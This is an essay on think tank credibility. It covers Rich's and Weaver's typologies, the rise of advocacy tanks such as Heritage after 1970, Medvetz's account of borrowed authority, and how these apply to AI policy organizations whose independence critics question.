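# Advocacy think tanks and the credibility of AI policy organizations

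## What a think tank is and why it depends on credibility

A think tank is an organization that studies public policy and tries to influence it. The Brookings Institution and the Heritage Foundation are two of the best-known American examples. Over the past decade, newer nonprofits and university centres have begun doing similar work on artificial intelligence. Their staff write reports on how governments should regulate AI, brief legislators, comment on draft rules and talk to the press. None of these organizations can pass laws or give orders to companies, so their influence depends largely on whether the people who can do so believe them.

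Think tanks in general have long faced the question of whether those people will believe them, but political scientists and sociologists were slow to study it. Rich (2004), in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise*, counted fewer than a dozen books on American think tanks since 1970, and no articles about them in three of political science's main journals over thirty years. Rich drew on 135 interviews, a survey of congressional staff and journalists, and case studies of the fights over health care, telecommunications and tax cuts, and found that the number of American think tanks had more than quadrupled since the 1970s but their influence had not kept pace. Rich attributed this to the open ideology of many newer think tanks and their pursuit of publicity, which had lowered officials' opinion of experts generally. If Rich is right and the pattern has lasted, an AI policy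 organization that opens a Washington office today will meet some distrust that other think tanks caused.

### What counts as a think tank

Rich defines a think tank as an independent nonprofit that represents no particular interest and relies mainly on expertise and ideas to win support and influence policy.

Independence rules out research offices inside government, such as the Congressional Research Service, which writes analyses for members of Congress. It also rules out bodies that officials control from outside. Rich dropped the Academy for State and Local Government from his count because government officials ran it. University research centres are also excluded, because professors advance in their disciplines by publishing in journals whose editors care more about scholarly debates than about what Congress will vote on next month.

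Because a think tank must not represent an interest, the definition excludes research units of interest groups, such as the Policy Institute of AARP, the large association for Americans aged 50 and over. "Nonprofit" has a legal meaning in the United States, where think tanks hold 501(c)(3) tax status, which covers charities and educational bodies. The last part of the definition concerns purpose, and Rich left out a foundation that studied cults and psychological manipulation because its staff aimed to educate and counsel the public rather than change policy.

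Rich uses "independence" to mean freedom from specific financial interests and from outside control, so a think tank can have a strong ideology and still be independent. The Heritage Foundation, which is openly conservative, meets this definition as well as Brookings does.

McGann (2016), in *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States*, concludes that there is no consensus on how to define a think tank, and counts most of what Rich leaves out, including the Congressional Research Service, AARP's research arm, university institutes such as Hoover at Stanford, and even the research arms of consulting firms. One of McGann's reasons is that RAND gets almost all its money from government contracts, yet everybody calls it a think tank. Another is that think tanks in Germany and the Netherlands often have close ties to political parties. McGann cites the political scientist Diane Stone, who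 calls the insistence on independence "a peculiarly Anglo-American predilection".

The choice of definition greatly affects the count. Rich started with a 1996 directory of 1,212 American organizations, removed all 625 with university ties and others that failed his tests, added four from other sources, and arrived at 306. He acknowledged that the lines were not sharp. Organizations themselves disagree about the label's value. The Aspen Institute denied in its promotional material that it was a think tank, while some interest groups worked hard to be called one because of the standing it could bring them.

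Rich's narrow definition is more useful than McGann's broad one for studying credibility because it picks out the organizations that have the least to rely on when people stop believing them.

### Influence without voters

An interest group can be wrong about many things and still get meetings with lawmakers. AARP reports that in 2025 it helped older Americans send more than 2.6 million messages to Congress in defence of Social Security. It has offices in every state and advocates for the 125 million Americans aged 50 and over. Its researchers also publish studies, but a member of Congress who finds a flaw in one still has to answer to older constituents.

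A think tank has no such voters, which is central to Rich's argument. Officials rarely see it as representing any identifiable group, so it cannot promise them votes or threaten to take votes away. Its influence has to come from how much they value its research. They judge the research partly by who stands behind it, so think tanks, including those with an obvious ideology, try to appear independent of narrow groups of supporters. A critic can therefore weaken a think tank without finding an error in its work. Showing, or merely suggesting, that a funder shaped the conclusions may be enough.

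In August 2017 the New York Times ran a story suggesting that New America, a Washington think tank that received money from Google, had pushed out a critic of Google. LSE's *How funder pressures can torpedo the credibility of research* (2017) presents the episode as a case in which credibility built over years was severely damaged in days.

AI groups now face attacks on their independence from more than one direction. Crozier's (2026) investigation for the conservative Washington Examiner, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, linked organizations that warn about AI to allies of the AI company Anthropic. Two months later, Bak-Coleman's (2026) *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* criticized the AI Evaluator Forum, a collection of twelve organizations that had published an open letter asking AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators.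 Bak-Coleman, who regards predictions that AI will destroy humanity as crankery, pointed to names that recur across the members' boards and to money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. Neither piece measures whether any official came to trust these groups less, but both target the groups' independence, as Rich's argument would lead one to expect.

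Some AI campaigners have tried to find a constituency. In May 2026, more than 60 supporters of President Trump, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter from a campaign named Humans First that called on Trump to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before their release. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, effective altruists' role in the campaign's origins made some Trump allies wonder whether it was "astroturf", a front for wealthy backers made to look like a grassroots movement. A new campaign therefore depends on credibility too, because it has to convince officials that its supporters are real before their numbers count for anything. AARP does not have this problem, because officials already know that older Americans exist and vote.

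Rich's argument needs one qualification. Research is a think tank's main resource, but its people are another important one. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes how new administrations fill political posts with people from think tanks that share their outlook, and how these recruits bring their former employers' ideas into government. A think tank with friends in the White House can therefore shape policy even if half of Congress dismisses everything it publishes, though it still needs a much smaller group of people to believe it.

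### Credibility, accuracy, visibility and influence

Persuasion researchers have long treated credibility as a judgment the audience makes. On Think Tanks' *De-constructing credibility* (2018) adopts their definition, in which a source is credible to the extent that its audience finds it believable. The audience decides this by assessing the source's expertise and trustworthiness. Audiences differ in what they know and want, so the same think tank can be credible to some and not to others. A claim about a think tank's credibility is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the audience.

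Credibility is easily confused with accuracy, visibility and influence, but an invented example shows how they differ. Suppose an institute studies a state bill requiring AI developers to report serious accidents, and estimates that compliance will cost a mid-sized company $200,000 a year. Sixty newspapers and websites print the figure, so the study is highly visible. The staff of the committee handling the bill don't believe the estimate because an AI company supplies a third of the institute's budget, so the institute has little credibility with them. A senator who already opposed the bill quotes the figure in debate, and an amendment exempting smaller companies passes by two votes. The study has probably had some influence, although nobody can be certain that the amendment would have failed without it. Three years later, the state auditor finds that companies actually spent an average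 of $195,000. The estimate was accurate, even though the committee staff, who were best placed to use it, had dismissed it.

People often pass off evidence about one of these four things as evidence about another. Press mentions measure visibility, but they are weak evidence of whether a legislator's staff trusted what they read. Influence is the hardest of the four to establish, and the result depends heavily on the standard used. 80,000 Hours quotes Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Woodrow Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington, as saying that most think tanks would probably fail most of the time if judged by whether governments adopted their policies.

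Credibility, research quality, visibility and past impact are separate, but they affect one another. On Think Tanks lists nine factors that people may consider when judging a think tank's credibility: research quality, visibility, past impact, independence, transparency about funding, staff credentials, networks, ideology and current circumstances. The list draws on theories from several fields and still needed testing on actual audiences. It treats research quality as the ultimate basis of credibility. That may be true in the long run, but busy readers can seldom check the quality of a study. Mendizabal observes in *From perception to objectivity* that people more often judge think tanks by a subjective impression of their credibility than by an objective assessment of their research.

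Think tank researchers know that their work depends on credibility, and they write accordingly. For *Producing Knowledge, Producing Credibility*, Tchilingirian (2018) interviewed 53 of them in London between 2012 and 2014, all from organizations that worked on British social policy. They said a think tank could lose credibility by contradicting its stated aims or the public's idea of it, by publishing research that looked as if a funder had led it, or by proposing something extreme, impractical or badly researched, a danger they described as "going bonkers". This last risk combines two different faults, since a proposal may be far outside ordinary politics and still rest on excellent research. The difference matters particularly to organizations that warn of catastrophe from AI, because their conclusions can sound extreme however carefully they reach them. The interviews record only what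 the writers of reports believe about their readers, and Tchilingirian stresses that readers decide whether a think tank is credible.

Readers also want to know what an expert is trying to do. The political scientist Roger Pielke coined widely used names for two of the possible roles. An issue advocate tries to narrow a decision maker's choices, often to one preferred option, while an honest broker sets out the range of options and may add new ones, much as a travel website lists flights without recommending a destination. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke considers open advocacy healthy in a democracy and reserves his criticism for "stealth" advocates, who present a preference as if it followed from the science alone. He also thinks that brokering is very hard for any one person and that committees do it best, which makes it harder for small think tanks to claim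 the role.

### AI policy organizations and their audiences

AI policy organizations are the nonprofits and university centres that produce research, advice or advocacy on how AI should be governed. The category is wider than Rich's. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*, for example, counts the Center for Security and Emerging Technology as a think tank, although it belongs to Georgetown University and Rich would have left it out. The line between these organizations and advocacy groups, which spend more of their time lobbying, is also blurred. AI policy organizations address several audiences at once. Legislative staff want help with bills on subjects they have had little time to study, agencies ask for comments on draft rules and standards, and journalists need someone to explain a new model or law quickly. Funders decide whether the work continues, and AI companies decide whether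 to adopt the practices it recommends. Each audience makes its own judgement, so the same thing can help an organization with one audience and hurt it with another. For example, an agency may see close contact with AI companies as a sign of expertise, while a journalist may suspect that the companies have captured the organization.

Nearly all the research that bears on AI policy organizations is older than they are, and most of it is about the United States. GovAI (2026), which describes itself as one of the first AI policy think tanks, dates its founding to 2016. Rich's book came out in 2004, and its ratings of think tanks by congressional staff and journalists are from 1997. His reasoning about voters should still apply, since AI think tanks, like Brookings, have none. The ratings are less likely to apply, because Congress and the press have changed a great deal since 1997 and the survey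 did not cover AI companies, whose cooperation many of today's organizations need.

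## Three models of think tank and the rise of advocacy after 1970

Political scientists usually sort American think tanks into the three kinds described in R. Kent Weaver's *The Changing World of Think Tanks* (1989): universities without students, contract researchers and advocacy tanks. Weaver, who worked at Brookings, argued that each kind has tensions built into it. Each kind gives officials a different reason to believe its work and a different reason to doubt it. Advocacy tanks began to multiply after 1970.

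### Weaver's three models

A university without students hires researchers with strong academic credentials and gives them a large say in what they study. Foundations, companies and individual donors pay for it. Its researchers mostly write books and journal articles, which they hope will change the direction of policy over many years. Rich repeats a joke that Weaver remembered from Brookings, that its scholars wrote their books for policymakers but college students read them. In *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States*, McGann, who developed the typology further with Weaver, writes that scholars want a study to be complete and properly qualified, while officials want it short and clear.

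Contract research organizations such as RAND and the Urban Institute hire much the same people, but a government agency commissions the work and largely decides the question. The researchers can therefore expect the agency to read their work, but it may dislike their conclusions. McGann describes a case from 1995, when the US Agency for International Development sponsored an American and a South African think tank to jointly study its programmes in South Africa. The think tanks concluded that the programmes deferred too often to the ruling African National Congress and were stunting civil society. The agency refused to release the study with that conclusion in it.

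Advocacy think tanks take a strong policy, partisan or ideological position and promote it aggressively. Their leaders set the agenda and recruit more from government, parties and interest groups than from universities. Weaver says they do little original research and instead put their own slant on others' findings. They need consistent values to keep their supporters and maintain their message, but the more inflexible those values seem, the more of their intended audience will ignore the message.

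| | University without students | Contract research organization | Advocacy tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the agenda | Researchers and foundations | The commissioning agency | The organization's leaders |
| Who pays | Foundations, companies, individuals | Mainly government agencies | Foundations, companies, individuals, often with a shared ideology or interest |
| Who works there | Academics with muted ideology | Academics with muted ideology | People with political or ideological credentials |
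| What it publishes | Books and journal articles | Reports for the client, not always public | Short papers on current issues |
| What counts as success | Long-term change in policy | A study the client can use | Winning a current debate |
| Main tension | Completeness against usefulness | Objectivity against the client's wishes | Firm values against looking objective |
| Examples | Brookings | RAND, Urban Institute | Heritage, Center for American Progress |

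McGann's table has no row on success, so the one here is an inference from the aims he attributes to each model. He adds a fourth type, the party think tank, which is more common outside the United States.

Weaver warned that the models are difficult to mix, and the tensions between them suggest why. An institute that takes an official position on a bill has a clearer message to market, but its economists can no longer disagree in public without embarrassing it, and some of them will have joined for the freedom to do so. If an institute evaluates an agency's programmes under contract while campaigning for the agency to get more money, readers have good reason to doubt the evaluations. Weaver also pointed out that think tank managers were looking for a niche in a crowded market while managing staff who might resist any direction.

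Many organizations mix the models. McGann considers hybrids the most recent trend, and the sociologist Thomas Medvetz rejects the idea that think tanks are a separate kind of organization that can be sorted into types. The typology is still useful for describing the choices a think tank's managers face.

### How Heritage broke with the older model

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) had trouble combining two of the models in the 1960s. New York businessmen and pro-market academics had founded it in 1938 to promote free enterprise, but Weaver and McGann class it as a university without students, and it generally tried to behave like one. But its head, William Baroody, became chief adviser to the conservative Barry Goldwater in the 1964 presidential election. *Have Think Tanks in Washington D.C. Become Politicized?* (Gilroy 2012) reports that AEI afterwards feared losing its tax exemption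 and became careful about appearing to influence votes.

This caution led indirectly to the founding of the Heritage Foundation. *Devaluing the Think Tank* (Troy 2012) retells the story from a history by Lee Edwards, a Heritage fellow. In 1971 AEI wrote a study of the benefits and drawbacks of a supersonic transport aircraft that Congress was considering funding. The study reached congressional offices a few days after the Senate voted 51 to 46 against the funding. Paul Weyrich, an aide to a Republican senator, called Baroody to ask why it had come so late. Baroody answered that AEI "didn't want to try to affect the outcome of the vote". Weyrich and Edwin Feulner, another congressional aide, thought such a study had no other purpose.

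Feulner and Weyrich founded Heritage in 1973, with money from the brewer Joseph Coors and other wealthy conservatives. The anecdote comes from Heritage's own circle and may be embellished, but the new organization worked as if its founders had drawn that lesson. They wanted research to arrive before the vote, in a form that a legislator would read. Heritage's "briefcase test" required that a member of Congress be able to finish a paper on the fifteen-minute ride from the airport to Capitol Hill. When hiring, Heritage cared less about academic qualifications than about whether people could start work at once.

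Heritage also declared its values openly. Burton Yale Pines, a senior vice president, described its goal as "a conservative nation" and its job as supplying policymakers with arguments for its side. McGann (1992), in *Academics to Ideologues*, quotes Pines and contrasts his view with Robert Brookings's hopes for objective analysis. In an obituary passage reprinted in Bunk's *The Trumpist Legacy of Ed Feulner and the Heritage Foundation*, Feulner openly calls Heritage "a secondhand dealer in ideas" that turned conservative beliefs into policy proposals.

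Heritage extended its marketing to fundraising, sending appeals by direct mail, a method that political campaigns used and most think tanks did not. According to McGann's later figures, individuals supplied 59 percent of its income. Feulner said he did not want to have to defend Heritage against the charge of "being a stooge of a small handful of major fatcats". Small donors offer some protection against that charge, but Troy observes that an organization that depends on direct mail has to keep showing its donors that it influences politics.

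The best-known product of the early years was *Mandate for Leadership*, a conservative agenda for the new Reagan administration with more than 2,000 recommendations, from policy towards the Soviet Union to small changes in environmental rules. Troy reports that the administration had adopted more than 60 percent of them by the end of Reagan's second term. This is weaker evidence of the book's influence than it seems, because Reagan had campaigned on some of the same ideas, including the across-the-board tax cuts that Troy gives as the most famous example. Many of the people who wrote the book also joined the administration. They may well have shaped the details, but nobody knows how many of the recommendations the administration would have adopted without the book.

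Before the 1970s, Brookings worked on almost the opposite principles. Robert Brookings, a St. Louis businessman, created it in 1927 by merging three institutions, and its charter committed it to research "independent of the special interests of any group". Its scholars were generally academics on loan, and they did not have to agree. In the 1930s some of them studied the causes of the Depression and helped Franklin Roosevelt's administration design its early economic agenda, while Brookings's president, Harold Moulton, was a leading opponent of the New Deal. An advocacy tank could hardly allow such a public split. By the 1950s and 1960s, according to Troy, most think tanks tried to clarify the alternatives for officials without choosing among them.

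The historian James A. Smith recalls that in the early 1980s, the staff and board of an older institute did not know what to make of the new conservative organizations or how to respond to them. The group included New Dealers, neoconservatives, businessmen and labour leaders, who shared a belief that serious research could improve policy. Smith describes them in the foreword to *Moving a Public Policy Agenda*, NCRP's 1997 report on conservative foundations.

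Heritage eventually grew to 300 employees and an annual budget of $90 million. It is now best known for Project 2025, its programme for a second Trump administration. Zerofsky interviewed current and former employees for *What the Crackup of the Heritage Foundation Says About the Post-Trump Right* (2026) and found the organization in an ideological and generational civil war. A declared ideology can't hold an advocacy think tank together once its supporters disagree about what that ideology is.

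### How many think tanks became ideological

Heritage is a single, famous example, so researchers have had to count think tanks to find out whether they changed in general. The totals depend on which organizations researchers include.

Using his narrow definition, Rich counts fewer than 70 American think tanks in 1970 and 306 in 1996. Well over half of those founded in between had an identifiable ideology, and the great majority of these were broadly conservative, favouring limited government, free enterprise and personal freedom. His growth curves are based on the founding dates of think tanks that still existed in the 1990s, so they probably undercount the early decades slightly.

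Gilroy limited his count to Washington but covered a whole century. He found 53 think tanks there in 1970, of which 18, or 34 percent, were ideological. Ideological think tanks became a majority in 1982, with 60 of 115, and remained one in every later year he counted. By 2010 the city had 264 think tanks, of which 154, or 58 percent, were ideological. Conservative organizations outnumbered liberal ones 104 to 50.

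Gilroy classified the think tanks by looking in their mission statements for phrases such as "limited government" or "social justice". He could compare 64 of his classifications with Rich's, and all but five matched. The method is sensible for such a large group, but as Gilroy acknowledges, a think tank can hide its leanings behind a neutral mission statement. The method also can't show whether a think tank's leanings changed, because he gave each one a single label, based mostly on its website in early 2011. A centrist institute that had drifted to the right since 1960 would be counted as conservative from the beginning. This weakens one of his main conclusions, that Washington's think tanks became politicized mainly because people founded new ideological ones, rather than because old ones changed.

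The two counts also define think tanks differently. Gilroy finds 211 in Washington alone for 1996, compared with Rich's 306 for the whole country, so Gilroy is probably including organizations that Rich would exclude. His definition covers nonprofits that produce research, analysis, advice or advocacy, and his examples include the Family Research Council and the Americans for Tax Reform Foundation. Including more advocacy groups raises the ideological share, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from a third to well over half, because Gilroy used the same definition at the start and end of the period.

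McGann's 1992 history gives a rougher check. Of the independent institutes that still existed when he wrote, 30 were founded from 1960 to 1975 and 55 from 1976 to 1990, an increase from about two a year to nearly four.

None of these figures is strictly a count of advocacy tanks. Gilroy treats an ideological mission as the mark of one, but in Weaver's typology an advocacy tank also markets short, timely work. Gilroy codes AEI as conservative, for example, while Weaver and McGann group it with Brookings as a university without students. The counts show that declared ideology became much more common, but they are weaker evidence of how many organizations adopted Heritage's methods.

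### Why the shift happened

Scholars offer several explanations, and the difficulty in choosing among them is that most of the supposed causes appeared at about the same time.

Gilroy considers money the main reason for the rise of advocacy think tanks. Older institutes were losing funding. A 1969 tax law barred private foundations from paying for efforts to influence legislation, and the scrutiny around it made large foundations more cautious about supporting think tanks. Defense Department spending on research and development fell from $31.8 billion in 1967 to $21.8 billion in 1980, in constant dollars, which hurt contract researchers. The Ford Foundation, once a major funder of centrist institutes, lost interest in paying for studies alone. Meanwhile, business was becoming more active in politics, and conservative foundations such as Olin, Scaife and Bradley were willing to support organizations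 that argued for free markets. Donors to these organizations could usually deduct their gifts from their taxes, because the law counts a think tank with any viewpoint as educational if it explains that viewpoint fully and fairly.

Stanford Social Innovation Review's *War of Ideas* attributes the conservative advantage to how donors gave their money, and uses spending figures for 2002 to reject the common explanation that conservatives simply spent more. Twelve conservative foundations spent about $29.5 million on policy institutes that year, less than a quarter of what the largest mainstream foundations spent. Twelve loosely comparable progressive foundations spent $37 million. Conservative donors give a similar account. Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Next Generation* describes their investment as modest by liberal standards but patient, since they supported institutions that might need a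 decade or more to mature.

Modest sums can also make a large difference to a small organization. The Nation's *$1 Billion for Conservative Ideas* reports that the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, grew from a budget of $500,000 in 1990 to $2.5 million in 1996. But these figures come from well after the boom began, so they can't establish what started it. For the 1970s the evidence is mostly individual cases, such as Coors's gift to Heritage and Charles Koch's support for the libertarian Cato Institute. The money clearly mattered in those cases, but they don't explain why rich people suddenly wanted to fund ideas.

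The breakdown of political consensus is a plausible explanation for the rise of advocacy think tanks after 1970. Rich notes that through the 1960s both parties broadly accepted Keynesian economics, in which government manages demand to keep employment up, and most visible fights were over which interests would benefit. Experts could look neutral because few people in power questioned their assumptions. When conservatives began to challenge those assumptions, they wanted experts of their own. The Bulwark's *The Trumpist Legacy of Ed Feulner and the Heritage Foundation* describes how activists wanted think tanks to break what they saw as a cycle, in which liberal professors thought of programmes, liberal journalists promoted them, and liberal politicians voted them into law and gave the professors more funding.

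This explanation accounts for the direction of the change as well as its size, since it predicts that most of the new ideological organizations would be conservative. But cause and effect are hard to separate, because Heritage and its allies helped destroy the old consensus. Ideological think tanks also existed well before the 1970s. AEI moved to Washington in 1943 to argue against keeping wartime economic controls, and the left-wing Institute for Policy Studies opened there in the early 1960s.

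Changes in Congress are a weaker explanation. McGann points to the fragmentation of American politics and the growth of professional staff in Congress and the executive branch, and argues that the new staff increased the need for outside research because they relied on think tanks for data and analysis. Gilroy adds that American parties are weak, so outsiders can approach individual members instead of having to persuade party leaders. But the parties were already weak when the first think tanks opened, so their weakness cannot by itself explain a change that came after 1970. More staff would also increase demand for all kinds of research, including neutral research, so staff growth alone does not explain why officials would prefer ideological research. Polarization between the parties may be part of the reason.

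Competition for money and attention probably reinforced the trend. Troy argues that as the number of think tanks grew, new ones stood out by being more strident. McGann sees ideology as one form of specialization, a way to serve a particular audience in a crowded market. His own evidence suggests there were other ways to specialize. The Institute for International Economics, founded in 1981, made its name by concentrating on a single subject, with a staff of economists and no obvious party line. Competition therefore better explains why new think tanks looked for a niche than why so many chose an ideological one.

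It does help explain changes at the older institutes, which Gilroy's counting method would miss. By 2001 Brookings had begun a series of short policy briefs and built a television studio, and AEI was publishing fewer, shorter books and more newspaper articles. Both were adapting to rivals that had shown how much attention such products could attract.

The evidence best supports the explanation that advocacy think tanks rose because conservatives wanted new ideas and donors were willing to fund them, and that competition later spread the methods. Gilroy and McGann trace events in order, which makes this sequence plausible, but neither compares Washington with a place where one of these causes was missing.

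### Whether the older think tanks were better

Troy, a former deputy secretary of health and human services, regards much of the change as a loss. He is a useful critic because he knows advocacy tanks from the inside. He worked at the Hudson Institute when he wrote the article and had earlier been a fellow at Heritage or otherwise affiliated with it. He had also lent his name, unpaid, to the American Action Forum, one of the newer activist organizations he describes.

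Troy's main complaint is that the newest think tanks defend a party's existing positions and add little to what politicians already think. His leading example is the Center for American Progress (CAP), which Democrats founded in 2003. In 2008 CAP devoted about 40 percent of its resources to communication and outreach, eight times the share at typical liberal policy organizations. Its communications director said that others tried to be objective and "we don't". Troy also cites AEI's Karlyn Bowman, who told Rich that think tank research was like paper money in Weimar Germany, because all of it had lost value as too many organizations issued it and too many of them openly advocated.

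Troy's staffing figures give the complaint some support. At a group of think tanks founded before 1960, 53 percent of scholars had doctorates, compared with 23 percent at those founded between 1960 and 1980 and 13 percent at those founded later. Troy does not name the think tanks in his groups, and he admits that people without doctorates can do excellent policy work. The figures are good evidence that newer think tanks have moved away from the university model, but much weaker evidence that the advice got worse. Showing that would require comparing the studies themselves.

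Gilroy makes the harsher charge that advocacy tanks have swamped Washington with unreliable and sloppy research. His data cannot support this, because a think tank's mission statement does not show whether its research is good. The same data show that the number of centrist think tanks rose from 35 in 1970 to 110 in 2010, even though they became a minority. Officials looking for non-ideological research therefore had more places to find it, though they also had more advocacy to ignore.

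The older think tanks were also less detached than their reputation implies. Rich businessmen paid for the first ones, and Gilroy argues that these donors preferred non-partisan expertise partly because they feared that popular anger over poverty and inequality would threaten their success. The charter of the Institute for Government Research, from which Brookings grew, called for an agency that would depend "neither upon politics nor upon an average public intelligence", which is a political view of who should govern, though not a partisan one.

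These scholars did not always stay out of live disputes, either. Galston (2016), in *The changing relationship between government and policy scholarship*, recounts how Moulton's studies of international debt influenced the Dawes Commission in the 1920s. Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, blamed Moulton at a press conference for a large reduction in France's debt. A decade later, a critical Brookings report on price controls under the National Recovery Act troubled Roosevelt enough that he set up a committee. In 1966, Lyndon Johnson praised Brookings for its objective writing and thanked it for fifty years of "telling the Government what to do".

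Troy accepts most of this. He writes that the early institutes could look objective only because a Washington elite shared their assumptions, and that their real value was the original, expert research they brought to policy problems. This narrows his complaint considerably, to the loss of that research, which an organization can do with or without a declared ideology.

Stone raises a related difficulty in *Garbage Cans, Recycling Bins or Think Tanks?*, which examines what she calls myths about policy institutes. She points out that the common description of a think tank as a bridge between research and policy presupposes a clear boundary between science and government. If scholars' choice of questions already reflects political assumptions, as it did at the early Brookings, then think tank research was never purely scientific. In that case, there was no neutral period from which think tanks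 could have declined into advocacy, although a long study still differs from a fifteen-minute briefing.

Some defenders of advocacy tanks argue that declaring an ideology is more honest than claiming to have none. A congressional aide who opens a Heritage paper knows which way it will lean and can allow for that. She may not make the same allowance for an institute that calls itself independent, even if its donors and staff have strong preferences. This argument fits Pielke's complaint about stealth advocates and is partly persuasive, but a declared ideology only helps readers allow for bias they can see. CAP often criticized the Bush administration over the war in Afghanistan. Troy cites an observation that after Obama had largely continued the same policies, CAP's Wonk Room blog went five months without a single story on the war. Readers who knew that CAP was liberal could discount what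 it published, but they would have had to notice the missing coverage themselves. A declared ideology also doesn't reveal who paid for a particular paper or what conclusions they hoped for.

The remaining defence is that rival advocates give officials more to choose from. Philanthropy Roundtable credits conservative donors with creating a robust debate where there had been little. Some of Troy's own examples also support this defence. The Progressive Policy Institute, which centrist Democrats founded in 1989 to move their party towards the centre, widened the options the party would consider. It usually had fewer than ten scholars, but it supplied Bill Clinton with ideas that became the AmeriCorps national service programme and gave him Democratic backing for work incentives in welfare.

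By 2010, however, conservatives had twice as many organizations in Washington as liberals, and a greater number of views does not guarantee that anyone compares them. When Congress prepared to renew the welfare law in 2002, experts' recommendations ranged from more housing vouchers and child care subsidies to programmes promoting marriage and sexual abstinence. Legislators had more varied proposals than a single Brookings study would have given them, but they could also find an expert to support almost any position they already held.

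## How think tanks draw authority from academia, politics, business and the media

A legislator who wants an expert's support needs other people to accept that person as an expert. Nobody certifies policy experts the way universities certify scholars or states license doctors. In *Hybrid intellectuals*, the American sociologist Medvetz (2006) argues that think tanks instead borrow authority from four better-established fields: academia, politics, business and journalism. He expanded the argument into a book, *Think Tanks in America*, in 2012. Weaver sorted think tanks into models, whereas Medvetz asks what mix of borrowed authority each one has.

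### Fields, capital and four roles

Medvetz takes his main concepts from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. A field is a social arena with its own rules, rewards and hierarchy. In academia, a physicist rises by publishing results that other physicists admire, and knowing a senator helps very little, though it may be what matters in politics. Capital is any resource that gives someone standing in a field, such as a degree, money, political access or press attention. People can often exchange one kind for another, as when a former ambassador gets invited onto television or a well-known professor gets a seat on a government commission.

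Think tanks compete for money, staff and attention, so they somewhat resemble a field. By the early 2000s they had a standard product, the short policy brief, and their own management handbooks, internship programmes and Washington softball league. But Medvetz calls them only a "proto-field", because most of their money, many of their staff and their standards for good work came from outside.

People who work at think tanks therefore model themselves on four older occupations. As scholars, they have to produce rigorous research and appear free of political pressure. Think tanks encourage the comparison by calling their staff "fellows" whatever their background, and Heritage has an endowed fellowship that resembles a university chair. As policymakers, they have to know which committee will handle a bill, who its senior members are and when it will vote. Richard Munson, who ran the Northeast-Midwest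 Institute, told Medvetz that one often had to ask of an idea, "Will it sell on the Hill?"

The third model is the entrepreneur, who sells ideas to legislators, donors and journalists. Clyde Prestowitz, founder of the Economic Strategy Institute, said a policy expert needs what salesmen call "closing ability", because sooner or later someone has to ask a donor for money or a legislator for a bill. The fourth is the journalist, who writes briefly and plainly. Mark Agrast, a fellow at the Center for American Progress, said most of its papers were less than ten pages long and its talking points took up one page.

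These roles conflict. A careful study may take three years, and Congress may pass the bill before the study is finished. Scholars are supposed to care little about publicity, yet Bruce Stokes, who had worked at several think tanks, thought some of the best people in the business were "shameless self-promoters". Crooked Timber's *Think Tank Sociology* (2008) quotes Medvetz, who called the result "an elaborate symbolic balancing act", in which experts announce their scholarly detachment while working to the political timetable.

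### Why a blurred identity can be an advantage

Think tanks do some of the work of academia, politics, business and the media. They probably do each job less well than a specialist would, but Medvetz thinks the mixture gives them their power. *Murky Power* (Medvetz, 2012) calls them "boundary organizations", which combine resources that seldom go together and so become go-betweens for the fields around them. According to Carrigan's review for the London School of Economics, Medvetz's 2012 book treats this ambiguous position as the key to think tanks' impact.

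A hypothetical economist leaves her university for a Washington institute. Reporters might value her as a scholar who returns calls quickly, committee staff as someone who understands their bill and might also write about it in the Washington Post, and donors as someone whom both reporters and staff listen to. Each audience would value her partly for what she has gained from the others. She would also be hard to criticize by the rules of any one field. If professors complained that her report skipped peer review, she could answer that Congress needed it quickly, and if a politician called it partisan, she could point to the data.

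On Think Tanks' *Book Review* (2014) describes the same manoeuvre more critically. It says think tanks claim academic qualifications but reject the academic way of working, and want to be relevant to politics without being partisan. The review interprets Medvetz as saying that think tanks deliberately create this in-between space to gain power.

Once a think tank is well known, its name can serve as a credential. The journalist Joshua Micah Marshall told Medvetz that news stories generally introduce a source as "a health care something at Heritage", or at Brookings, and give readers no further evidence of expertise. David Keene, chairman of the American Conservative Union, described a similar use in government. Presidents tend to fill senior posts with people who held junior ones in an earlier administration, and few conservatives had that experience after their long period out of power.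 Think tanks gave conservatives another way to build a record.

### What the career data show

Medvetz drew on 15 archive collections, 45 interviews, and a database of the education and careers of 1,011 experts at 22 leading think tanks. His tables cover 21 of those think tanks. He interviewed people at every level of think tanks, as well as congressional staff, reporters and foundation officials who dealt with them.

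About 51 percent of the experts whose education Medvetz could establish had doctorates, and another 11 percent had professional degrees. Among full-time social science teachers at American universities and colleges, 93.5 percent had one or the other. The share with doctorates varied greatly between think tanks. Most experts at Brookings, the Hoover Institution and the Institute for International Economics had them, while Heritage ranked in the bottom third, although Medvetz describes it as the think tank most often judged dominant in Washington.

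He could trace the careers of 876 experts. About 57 percent had worked in at least two of the four fields, and only 12.6 percent had purely academic careers. Purely academic careers were not the most common kind at any of the think tanks, even those with the most scholarly reputations. At Heritage, the largest group, 30 percent, had worked only in government. At Brookings, the largest group, 37 percent, had worked in both academia and government, which refines Weaver's picture of the university without students.

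Medvetz draws the stronger conclusion that "hacks," Washington's nickname for experts close to politics, dominate the "wonks," who are closer to academia. His interviews partly support this. Several people treated being too scholarly as a serious fault, and Stokes said that having been an undersecretary of state twenty years ago could give someone an aura even on subjects he had never handled in office.

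The database is weaker support because it describes the backgrounds of the people think tanks employed, but does not measure whose advice officials took or who had more power inside each organization. Heritage and Brookings both did well, although Heritage had few staff with doctorates and Brookings had many. The safest reading is that a think tank could reach the top without much academic capital, which is a weaker claim than that political connections mattered more than scholarship.

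### How Brookings came to want television

In 1973 the public broadcaster PBS invited Stephen Hess, a Brookings fellow, to comment during its coverage of the Watergate hearings. Hess was willing, but his boss, Kermit Gordon, disapproved. *Received wisdom* (2014), a Columbia Journalism Review article on Medvetz's book, explains that punditry then seemed strange and slightly unsavoury for a Brookings scholar. Brookings expected its fellows to take their knowledge directly to policymakers and private institutions, not to a television audience. In Bourdieu's terms, Gordon was protecting academic capital from a field where it might lose value.

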